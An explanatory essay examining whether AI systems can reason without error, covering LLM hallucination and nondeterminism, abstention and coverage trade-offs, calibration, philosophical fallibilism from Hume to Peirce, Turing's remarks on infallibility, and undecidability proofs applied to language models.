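# Whether Error-Free Reasoning Is Achievable in Artificial Systems

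## What counts as an error, and three meanings of "error-free"

Most computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text. These programs sometimes state falsehoods as fact or draw conclusions that do not follow from what they have just written. Developers have made these errors rarer, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can eliminate them, partly because "error-free" can mean at least three things.

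### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues write as p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

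Developers train these models in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Nobody labels the sentences in that text true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it on feedback, often people's judgments of which answers are better. This further training also makes models prone to agree with their users, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers. Neither stage gives the model a store of verified facts to consult, though developers can connect it to a search engine or a database.

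A chatbot can answer with a fluent guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. One reason is that the software usually samples each token, meaning it picks one at random according to the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. This should make the output repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that one model, given the prompt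 "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause was rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. On a shared server, that order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix makes a system repeatable but doesn't make it correct, because the system repeats its mistakes too.

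Whether a model makes an error can also depend on how a question is worded. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked models each question in 30 paraphrases that added no information. Models correctly answered some questions they had first got wrong when given at least one other wording or setting. The researchers call these errors semantic illusions, after a well-known effect in people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. They call errors that persisted through every rewording confabulations, and suspect that in those cases the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it.

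Because answers vary, "can this system answer this question?" has two readings. Pass@k is the chance of being right at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance of being right in all k. If a system is right 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 is above 99.9% while its pass^5 is about 33%.

### Hallucinations and reasoning errors

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, though researchers have not settled on a definition. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 of whom said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty. Four said their own paper had done so. Two published hallucination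 rates may therefore count different things.

Some writers sort hallucinations by what they conflict with. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the material the user supplied, as when an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. Extrinsic hallucinations conflict with the training data or with reality. Other schemes use the term more broadly. *HalluScope* (2026), which diagnoses errors in models that handle images as well as text, also counts invalid inferences and arithmetic mistakes as hallucinations.

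Those last two should be classed separately, as reasoning errors. A reasoning error is a step in an argument or calculation that does not follow from what came before, whether or not the final answer is right. Looking up the facts will expose a hallucination, but it may not expose a bad inference between two true statements.

Logicians have long distinguished the validity of an argument from the truth of its premises. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, so a valid argument can have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold can travel through time, then every toaster can travel through time. The reasoning is valid even though the conclusion is absurd. A model that hallucinates a premise and then reasons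 validly from it can likewise reach a false conclusion.

An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives there too, and so he must be a pope. Every line was true during his papacy, but the argument is invalid. It has the same form as "all basketballs are round; the Earth is round; therefore the Earth is a basketball".

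Language models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Many write out a trace, a record of intermediate steps, before they answer. In the tests for *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that grades reasoning step by step, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. A step is unfaithful if the text the model was given does not support it, so the figure includes traces where the model relied on a memorised fact. It also includes traces where the model made a mistake and later corrected it.

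How much such flaws matter depends on where they occur in the reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that combined a reasoning error with a correct final answer. Eight of the errors were in exploratory branches or were later repaired by the model, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the conclusion. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two traces, where the model was right by luck. The sample is small, but checking only the final answers would have revealed none of these errors.

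### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

A machine can produce falsehoods without any fault in its workings. Turing (1950) made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, in reply to people who held that machines cannot make mistakes. He thought they were confusing such falsehoods with "errors of functioning", which occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore errors of functioning and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and cannot break down. In that sense, machines never make mistakes.

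"Errors of conclusion" arise only when people attach a meaning to the output. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" may be working perfectly, but its output is still false. Turing also gave a less contrived example, a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from observed cases. He wrote that such a method must be expected to lead "occasionally to erroneous results".

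Turing's sample dialogue contains a wrong answer. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Later in the paper, Turing remarks that a machine trying to pass for a human would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, in which case a wrong sum would mean the program was working as intended.

Language models are close to his machine that works by induction. ChatGPT expanded "PGGB" wrongly, but there is no reason to think that a chip had failed. The hardware carried out the calculation that training had set up, and the output was false, so more reliable hardware would not have helped. The rounding effects in the Feynman experiment are a borderline case, because the processors rounded as their designers intended, but few people who set the temperature to 0 expect 80 different texts.

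### Always right, sound, and bounded error

Turing also noted that for any given machine there are questions it will either answer wrongly or not answer at all. The meanings of "error-free" differ mainly in whether giving no answer counts as a failure.

A system is always right in a stated domain if it answers every question in that domain correctly. A system is sound if every answer it gives is correct, even if it declines to answer some questions. A system has bounded error if its error rate on a stated kind of question stays below a stated figure, such as one in 1,000.

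*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) defines soundness precisely for yes-or-no questions. The system is asked whether x is in a set A, and it outputs Yes, No or Abstain. It hallucinates if it outputs No when x is in A, or Yes when x is not. Abstaining never counts as a hallucination. The system is sound for A if it never hallucinates, and it covers a set of questions D if it answers Yes or No to every question in D. A system that is sound and covers the whole domain is always right.

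Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question is sound but useless, so a claim of soundness means little without a statement of how much the system covers.

(Logicians use "sound" in two other ways, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. A sound argument is a valid one with true premises. A sound logical calculus is one in which every derivable theorem is valid, and this second use is a close relative of the sense above.)

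The three meanings run from strong to weak. A system that is always right is sound, and a sound system has an error rate of zero, so it also satisfies any bound on error. A system that meets a weaker meaning need not meet a stronger one, and testing cannot show that it does. For example, a system with a true error rate of 0.3% would answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake about one time in twenty. Passing such a test therefore supports a claim of bounded error, but establishing soundness requires an argument that covers every possible case.

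Engineers can also build a bound on the error rate into a system. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) starts with any score of the model's uncertainty and a set of questions with known answers. For each possible cut-off on the score, it estimates the error rate among the answers that would pass and adds a safety margin for the limited sample size. It then chooses the most permissive cut-off that still meets the target error rate. The bound holds with high probability rather than certainty, and this kind of guarantee applies only to new questions that resemble the ones used to set it.

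Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing these meanings up. Cossio calls hallucination inevitable for any computable language model, while OpenAI lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions. Under Cossio's definition, a model hallucinates if its output differs from the one correct output for even a single input, so "I don't know" is a failure wherever a correct answer exists. OpenAI objects that models can abstain when uncertain. A model could therefore be unable to always be right, as Cossio claims, and still be sound, as OpenAI's position allows.

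### Two systems, 1,000 questions

Abstention is the technical term for declining to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking a mistake. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a selector g outputs 1 to answer and 0 to abstain, so coverage is the probability that g = 1, and selective risk is the average loss on the questions where g = 1. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

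Suppose two systems face the same 1,000 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 700 right. System B declines 400 that it is unsure of, answers the other 600 and gets 570 right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 570 |
| Wrong answers | 300 | 30 |
| Declined | 0 | 400 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 70% | 57% |
| Coverage (answers out of all questions) | 100% | 60% |
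| Error rate among answers given | 30% | 5% |

System A has higher accuracy, but System B has a lower error rate among the answers it gives (30 ÷ 600, against 300 ÷ 1,000). They could be the same model, with a rule added in B that withholds low-confidence answers. The 400 withheld answers would then have included 130 right ones and 270 wrong ones. Which system is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and a withheld one scores 0, then A scores 700 − 300L and B scores 570 − 30L, so B scores higher once L exceeds 130/270, or about 0.48. A is better for a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong guesses, while almost anyone would choose B for drug doses.

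Neither system is always right, and neither is sound. If the standard is an error rate below 10% among answers given, B meets it and A does not. The phrase "among answers given" matters because B's 30 mistakes are 5% of its answers but only 3% of all questions, and a reported "error rate" could be either figure.

In 2025, OpenAI published results for two models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, was wrong on 54% of the questions it answered.

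How well a system decides when to abstain depends on its confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. When a calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Kalai and colleagues use the older comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Calibration does not imply knowledge. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. To abstain well, a system also needs to be more confident on the questions it will get right than on those it will get wrong.

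### Which meaning each position concerns

The argument that no error-free mind has ever been known concerns minds that answer every sort of question without error, so it applies to systems that are always right, or nearly so. Theorems of logic also apply to this standard when a system must answer every question. When the system may abstain, they limit how much it can cover while remaining sound, which is Imamura's subject. The statistical theorems of Kalai and colleagues set a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate, so they concern bounded error.

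The counterargument from formal systems is about soundness. It relies on proof checkers, programs that accept a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and many questions will go unanswered under this approach. Claims about repetition and voting concern bounded error, as do measurements of how often current models go wrong. The dispute over whether a system can tell when it is likely to be wrong is about how close it can come to soundness while still answering enough questions to be useful.

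## The argument that no error-free mind has ever been known

Many people who doubt that anyone can build an error-free reasoner start from a simple observation: nobody has ever met one. Accountants add up columns wrongly, chess champions blunder, and good mathematicians publish proofs with holes in them. No single author seems to own the argument that grows out of this observation, but its parts are familiar and fit together roughly like this:

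1. Every mind that anyone has studied makes errors.
2. The main causes are limited evidence, limited time and limited memory.
3. Those limits are not peculiar to brains. They apply to anything that has to reason about the world.
4. An artificial mind will therefore probably make errors too.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion can only be probable. Its strength depends largely on the two premises about causes, because a cause that affects every mind gives some reason to expect the next mind to resemble the others. Without those premises, the argument would be like concluding that all swans are white after seeing only European ones.

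The human brain shows that the laws of physics allow general intelligence, the ability to handle many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones, whereas no error-free mind is known. Still, a missing precedent is weak evidence that something is impossible. In 1900 nobody knew of an animal or machine that had ever left the Earth's atmosphere, and rockets did so within fifty years.

### How good reasoners go wrong

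The classic account of error in careful reasoning is Hume's, from the eighteenth century. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that the rules of arithmetic and geometry are "certain and infallible" but the people who apply them are not. He proposed treating reason as a kind of cause that normally produces truth and that other causes sometimes interrupt. How far to trust a calculation then depends on how often the person has been right before and how intricate the problem is.

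Hume thought that even experts do not fully trust their own reasoning. A mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he goes over the steps, grows more when his friends approve, and peaks when the learned world agrees. Merchants with long accounts rely on the way the accounts are laid out as well as on the accountant's skill. Hume then extended the doubt to the simplest sums. A long addition is a series of short ones, so if every short one were certain, the total would be certain too. Since nobody claims certainty for a long total, he concluded that even a single addition is only highly probable.

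Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, accepts the basic point but notes that it may not reach every judgment, because people seem to grasp some truths at once, without calculating. He illustrates the rest with a quadratic equation. Suppose a wrong solution will cost you $1,000, and your record suggests that you solve such equations correctly 95% of the time. A fair price for insurance against a mistake is then $50, however reliable the method of solution may be. (The 95% is Millican's supposition, not a measurement.)

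Psychologists have found high error rates in some tests of human reasoning. In the 1960s Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible faces are A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to test is "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right cards to turn over are A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. In Wason's early experiments, fewer than one person in ten got this kind of problem right.

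That figure is not an error rate for human reasoning in general, because the task is somewhat misleading and people do much better when the rule concerns a familiar matter such as the legal drinking age. But the result is still a problem for the premise about causes. People have all the information they need, the problem involves only four cards, and there is no need to hurry, so limits of evidence, memory and time do not obviously explain the mistake. A short computer program would never make it. At least some human errors seem to come from the particular way human minds work.

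### Are the causes general?

The case for a general cause of error is strongest for reasoning from evidence. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the name fallibilism to the view that people can never be absolutely certain about questions of fact. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, he argued that all reasoning about such questions judges a whole collection by a sample. The unsampled part may be utterly unlike the sample, and a finite sample cannot establish an exact proportion or rule out rare exceptions. These limits do not depend on what the reasoner is made of, so they apply to a computer that learns from data as well as to a scientist.

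*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) applies a version of this argument to language models. It treats a model as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which training fits to a finite set of examples. Many mappings fit the same examples but give different outputs for other inputs, and nothing in training shows which will be right on unseen cases. In what Xu calls a closed world, new questions resemble the training examples, so more data can make errors rare. An open world has no fixed limits on space, time or the range of tasks, and past experience there guarantees nothing about the future. Xu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's story of the turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the day it is slaughtered.

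Xu distinguishes two types of hallucination. In Type I, which Xu calls false memorization, the model contradicts something in its own training data. Developers can in principle correct all such errors, because the training data are finite. Type II is false generalization, where the model extends what it has learned to a new case and gets it wrong. Xu considers this type inevitable in an open world. People make both kinds of mistake: many remember, wrongly, that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s, and limited observation once led people to place the Earth at the centre of the universe. (Xu counts a third source of error separately. A model that names Chang'an as the capital of China has outdated knowledge, in Xu's terms, and is not hallucinating, though its answer is just as false.)

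Xu accepts "I don't know" as an answer to problems that have no solution or that exceed the machine's resources, but not as a general remedy, because a system that has learned "1 + 1 = 2" and "x × 2 = x + x" should be able to work out 1 × 2. A system that answered only from its records would be little more than a database. Xu also expects little from a second model that screens the first one's answers, since the screening model also has to generalise to cases it has never seen.

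The multiplication example is a poor one for Xu's purpose, however. The value of 1 × 2 follows from the two stated facts by substitution, so a system could go beyond its records to work it out without guessing. Such deduction carries no inductive risk if the system performs it correctly. Proof checkers work this way, so a machine need not be either a database or a fallible guesser. Xu's argument is much more convincing for questions that deduction from known facts cannot settle, such as what a rover will find on an unfamiliar planet.

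The mistakes today's AI systems make are also evidence about whether human and machine errors share the same causes. Schneier and Sanders (2025) write in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and to vary with tiredness and distraction. People who get calculus wrong will often say that they don't know calculus. The language models of early 2025 made mistakes that seemed randomly scattered across subjects, and they were as confident when wrong as when right. If the same few limits produced all errors in the same way, the two patterns would probably look more alike. Some of the differences are smaller than they appear, since the wording of a question can sway people as well as models. But a mind's design evidently has a large influence on which errors it makes, and possibly on how many.

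### What Turing said about infallibility

The most quoted remark on this subject comes from Alan Turing's *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), about a computer then being designed at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Near the end of the lecture, which he gave to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February that year, Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". His point in context is narrower than a law of nature that intelligence always brings mistakes, which is how the sentence sounds on its own.

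Turing was answering an argument against intelligent machines. Logicians had shown that for certain logical systems no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, a result known as undecidability. A machine built to do this must therefore sometimes give no answer. The argument held that a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

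Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its designers could make it give occasional wrong answers instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. People tend to overlook those blunders and allow another attempt, but they would probably not be as forgiving of a machine. He added that the theorems do not address how much intelligence a machine might display if it did not claim to be infallible.

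Turing's remark was a defence of machine intelligence, and it does not imply that every intelligent machine must state falsehoods. The machine in the original argument is sound, meaning that it never states a falsehood, but it is not always right because it gives no answer for some formulas. Turing's conclusion applies only to machines that are required always to be right, and he thought it unfair to hold machines to that standard when no mathematician meets it.

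Later writers have given other reasons for the same sentence. Carlos Gershenson's *AI's errors may be impossible to eliminate* (The Conversation, 2025; republished by Stuff) links it to learning, on the grounds that learning is essential to intelligence and people usually learn from mistakes. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) takes Turing to be asking whether human intelligence needs a random element that can also cause errors. Turing gave neither reason in this passage. Even if learning requires mistakes, a system could make them in private and stop making them before anyone relies on it.

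Gershenson's article does offer separate evidence for a general cause. It describes a July 2025 study in which he and his colleagues showed that certain datasets may be impossible to sort perfectly into clear categories. Any system that has to classify every item in such a dataset may therefore be bound to make at least a certain number of errors.

### Are there enough cases?

The billions of people who have made mistakes are not billions of independent tests, because all known animals share a common ancestry and human brains are much alike. If some accident of evolutionary history makes brains error-prone, every known mind has inherited it.

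Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the argument depends on whether known minds count as independent cases. Suppose that something has happened in all of n independent trials, and that every possible frequency seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability that it will happen in the next trial is then (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With 1,000 independent erring minds, the probability that the next mind would err is 99.9%. If all known minds count as a single case, it is about 67%. Nobody knows the right value of n, and the assumption about equally likely frequencies is itself doubtful, but the number of known minds is weaker evidence than it first seems.

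Peirce saw another gap in inductions of this kind. He wrote that even if we knew the ratio of sinful men to all men was exactly 1 to 1, there could still be a finite number of sinless men among infinite generations. By the same reasoning, an error-free mind could exist even if every known mind has erred. Fallibilism therefore limits the inductive argument as well as supporting it.

A defender can answer that the argument rests on more than the number of minds observed. If finite evidence is enough to cause error, examining minds from a second lineage would add little. Language models might also serve as a new case, because they were designed by engineers rather than by natural selection, and they err too. But they learned from text that people wrote, including people's mistakes, so they are less independent of human minds than their origin suggests. Their errors are better evidence about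 this way of building machines than about artificial minds in general.

### Did evolution settle for less?

Natural selection favours accuracy only so far as it helps an animal to survive and reproduce. An animal that flees at every rustle in the grass will often be wrong about predators, but it may outlive one that stops to make sure. Brains are also limited by the energy an animal can get from food. Human error rates may therefore show what was good enough for our ancestors, and a machine built for accuracy could do much better.

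This is a good objection to anyone who treats the human error rate as the lowest a machine could reach. Engineers also have limited resources, but they can spend far more time and energy on a single important question than any brain could, and they can use it for checking. Hume's mathematician does this on a small scale when he rereads a proof. Wason's results also fit the objection well, since the mistakes people make with his cards look like by-products of quick habits that work well enough elsewhere.

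Extra effort cannot supply missing evidence. A machine with unlimited computing power that has only a record of the turkey's past meals cannot deduce the date of the slaughter. It could decline to predict, but if it has to answer, it may be wrong. The evolutionary objection therefore weakens the parts of the argument that concern time and memory, but not the part about evidence.

### What about calculators?

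A pocket calculator is more reliable at addition than any accountant. Turing told the same audience in 1947 that a digital machine can work to any desired accuracy with only a slight increase in equipment (the passage is reproduced in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He explained that human computers, the people who then did calculations by hand, could use common sense to judge how accurate their answers were. A machine had no common sense, so mathematicians would have to prove inequalities that bounded its error. Turing also wanted programs to check frequently that certain identities still held, and to stop the machine if one failed.

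The usual reply is that calculators aren't minds. If "mind" means something with general abilities, calculators don't qualify, and it remains true that every known mind has made errors. This reply is legitimate only if the definition is fixed in advance. Someone who stops calling a machine a mind as soon as it proves reliable has made the first premise true by definition, so the premise is no longer evidence about what engineers can build.

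Xu avoids this problem by defining an intelligent system as one that can cope with an unbounded range of tasks that nobody specified when it was made. This definition excludes a calculator because it is narrow, regardless of its accuracy. But the argument then no longer applies to narrow systems, and it supports few conclusions about a general system that passes its arithmetic to a calculator, or its proofs to a proof checker, and reports only the results.

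People have long relied on checks to reduce errors. Hume's merchants trusted the structure of the accounts more than the skill of the accountant, and Schneier and Sanders list modern counterparts such as double-entry bookkeeping, appeal courts and the counting of surgical instruments after an operation. Even if every mind errs, an organisation with good checks can make fewer errors than any of its members. The checks are also fallible whenever they depend on people or on guesses about the world.

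### Can err, does err, and can't be known not to err

Separating three claims makes the argument easier to judge. The first is that a system can err, meaning that it would give a wrong answer in some possible circumstances. The second is that it does err at some point in its actual use. The third is that nobody could know that it never errs. The first claim does not imply the second, since a student who is capable of mistakes may still get full marks in an exam. Nor does the third imply the second, since a machine might never make a mistake even if nobody could establish that.

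Xu's open-world argument shows that past experience cannot guarantee correct answers, which means that a learning system can err. Showing that it will err requires an assumption about how its chance of error changes over time. If a system has a fixed one-in-a-million chance of error on each question, independently of the others, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a million answers, and a mistake becomes practically certain over a long enough run. If the chance of error instead starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with every question, the chances for all future questions add up to only 0.2%, so the system will probably never err, although it could err on any of them. Real systems that keep meeting new kinds of question are unlikely to improve so neatly.

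Hume's arguments mostly concern what a reasoner can know. He argued that every calculation is open to doubt, and so is the estimate of one's own reliability, the estimate of that estimate, and so on without end. He thought each new doubt must further reduce the original confidence until nothing remained. He did not expect anyone to stop believing things as a result, because he thought nature compels people to judge just as it compels them to breathe, and the mind soon tires of such abstract reflections.

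If this regress worked, it would undermine even a claim of bounded error, since any estimated error rate would be open to the same doubts. But the regress has a mathematical flaw. Suppose a mathematician estimates that she has a 95% chance of solving an equation correctly, and is 90% sure of that estimate. Multiplying the two gives 85.5%, and further multiplications would lower the figure further. But multiplying leaves out the cases where her estimate is wrong and her solution is still right. If she is right in 80% of the cases where her estimate is wrong, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 93.5%. If she is right in 99% of them, the total is 95.4%, slightly more than she started with. Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue that Hume lacked the formal tools to distinguish a version of his argument that obeys the laws of probability from one that does not.

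Millican's more basic objection is that reason does not oblige anyone to begin this series of checks. Checking how reliable you are with quadratic equations makes sense if you are thinking of buying insurance. Checking how well you estimate your own reliability makes sense only if you have new information about it, such as a record of past estimates. Even then, the result is unlikely to change which solution you prefer. Millican also points out that it is odd to start from a record of successes and failures and end in total doubt, even when the record is excellent.

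A reasoner can expect to have made errors without being able to find them. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) considers an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one statement in this one is false. Each belief seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. One of Makinson's examples is the preface to R. L. Wilder's 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, in which Wilder thanks his colleagues and takes the blame for the errors "to be found herein".

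Makinson tentatively suggests that each belief can be rational on its own while the whole set is not. He admits the unwelcome result that the author must change his beliefs if he wants a rational set. The puzzle looks less strange if beliefs come in degrees. An author who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 independent statements should expect about one error, and should think it more likely than not that the book contains at least one. He can still be almost sure of any particular page.

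Now suppose that the book contains no errors. The author's evidence is the same as before, so he should write the same preface. Similarly, if an artificial system became error-free but its track record were the only evidence available, the system and its users would still have reason to expect mistakes. To rule out mistakes, they would need another kind of evidence, such as a proof that covers every case.

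Fallibilists would say that a proof does not bring absolute certainty either. Peirce asked his audience whether they would stake a fortune against one cent on twice two being four, given that a hypnotist might have planted the idea or that they might be temporarily insane. He thought they should refuse, because anyone who kept making such bets would lose before reaching very many millions of them. He did not think the answer was probably something other than four, and he allowed that people may have sure knowledge of the creations of their own minds, including the number system.

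Fallibilist doubt applies to every belief anyone has, so it gives no special reason to distrust machines. It is also compatible with very high reliability. Peirce estimated that no truth of science justifies a bet at odds of more than about a million million to one. Fallibilism would still apply to a machine that matched those odds by giving only about one wrong answer in a million million.

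## Proofs that some wrong answers or silences are unavoidable

Logicians have proved that, for certain sets of questions, any computer system must get some wrong or leave some unanswered. This is a narrower claim than the fallibilist view that every belief is open to some doubt. The first such proofs date from the 1930s, and several recent papers adapt them to language models. Nobody seriously disputes the early proofs, but researchers disagree about how much they imply for the questions people actually ask.

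### Systems that must always answer

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Many questions in mathematics can be restated as halting questions. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. Suppose someone claims to have such a program, H, which always replies either "stops" or "runs forever". The proof goes like this:

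1. Write a new program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input. D uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If H replies "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H replies "runs forever", D stops at once.
3. Now give D its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D loops forever. If H predicts that D will run forever, D stops.

Either way, H is wrong about D. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a hand-written program. H is also wrong infinitely often, because anyone can add a meaningless comment to D and repeat the argument with the new version. Giving H a special rule with the right answer about D wouldn't fix this, because the repaired H would be a different program, with a new D that it gets wrong.

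Logicians call a set of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no computer program can answer all of them correctly. Only infinite sets can be undecidable. For any finite set, a table of the right answers exists and a program could read from it, although filling in the table may be extremely hard.

### A truth that differs from every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) applied this style of argument to language models. They consider a world in which every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function f, the ground truth. A model learns from examples of f, one after another. They say the model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's for at least one input.

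Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models give these answers to three questions:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct answer (f) | 5 | 3 | 4 |

We construct f by adding 1 to each answer on the diagonal (4, 2 and 3). Model 0 is then wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1 and model 2 on question 2. A model may still be right on other questions, as model 2 is on question 0.

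The full proof uses an infinite table with a row for every training stage of every model in a set that a program can list. One such set contains every model whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which according to Xu and colleagues includes all existing language models. A small change to f makes each model wrong on every question from its own number onwards. The correct answer to question 5, for example, is chosen to differ from the answers of models 0 to 5. The same reasoning works for any single model, since its training stages also form a list.

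The proof's weak point is its choice of f, a truth it constructs to contradict the models. Facts about sharks or the French Revolution do not depend on what any model outputs. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real one, nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world either. That inference is too quick, because the theorem shows that no model can learn every possible function from examples but leaves open whether a model can learn the functions people care about. This limit is close to the problem of induction, which underlies the open-world argument by a different Xu.

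Xu and colleagues also give examples that do not depend on an artificial f. For example, a model with limited computing time cannot list every string of n characters made from two letters, because there are 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. These are real tasks with clear answers, though listing all those strings has little practical use.

They acknowledge that their theorem does not cover models that receive knowledge from sources other than training examples, such as a database, a search engine or a calculator. The halting argument does cover these models, because a model with a calculator attached is still a computer program.

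Their definition, like Cossio's, counts "I don't know" as an error. In their discussion they are more lenient and allow a model to refuse any number of questions. But they point out that once it answers a question outside its training data, there is some possible f for which the answer is wrong. That is true, but if f can be any function at all, it is also true of a calculator's answer to 2 + 2.

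### What a sound system has to leave out

It is easy to build a sound system, one that is never wrong, for answering whether a program will stop. The system runs the program for a billion steps, answers "stops" if the program has stopped, and otherwise answers "I don't know". Its designers can make it answer more often by programming it to detect common kinds of endless loop. Imamura uses a classical result about pairs of sets to determine how far such improvements can go.

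A standard set of axioms for whole-number arithmetic proves some sentences, such as "there is no largest prime", and refutes others, such as "17 is even". If the axioms are consistent, no sentence is both provable and refutable, and Gödel showed in 1931 that some are neither. One could require a system to answer Yes to every provable sentence, answer No to every refutable one, and always finish. On the remaining sentences, it may give any answer or abstain.

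No computer system can do this. Gödel found a way to write statements about calculations as statements about numbers, and with his method a logician can write an arithmetical sentence, S, which amounts to "the system does not answer Yes to S". There are two cases:

- The system answers Yes. Its run is a finished calculation, which the axioms are strong enough to verify step by step. They therefore refute S, and the system should have answered No.
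- The system answers No or abstains. The axioms can verify that too, so S is provable, and the system should have answered Yes.

Logicians call the provable and refutable sentences computably inseparable, because no program can sort one set from the other. Imamura credits this result to work Raymond Smullyan published in 1958. Imamura's contribution is to interpret it as a trade-off. A system can stay sound by abstaining, but then it cannot answer every question that the axioms settle.

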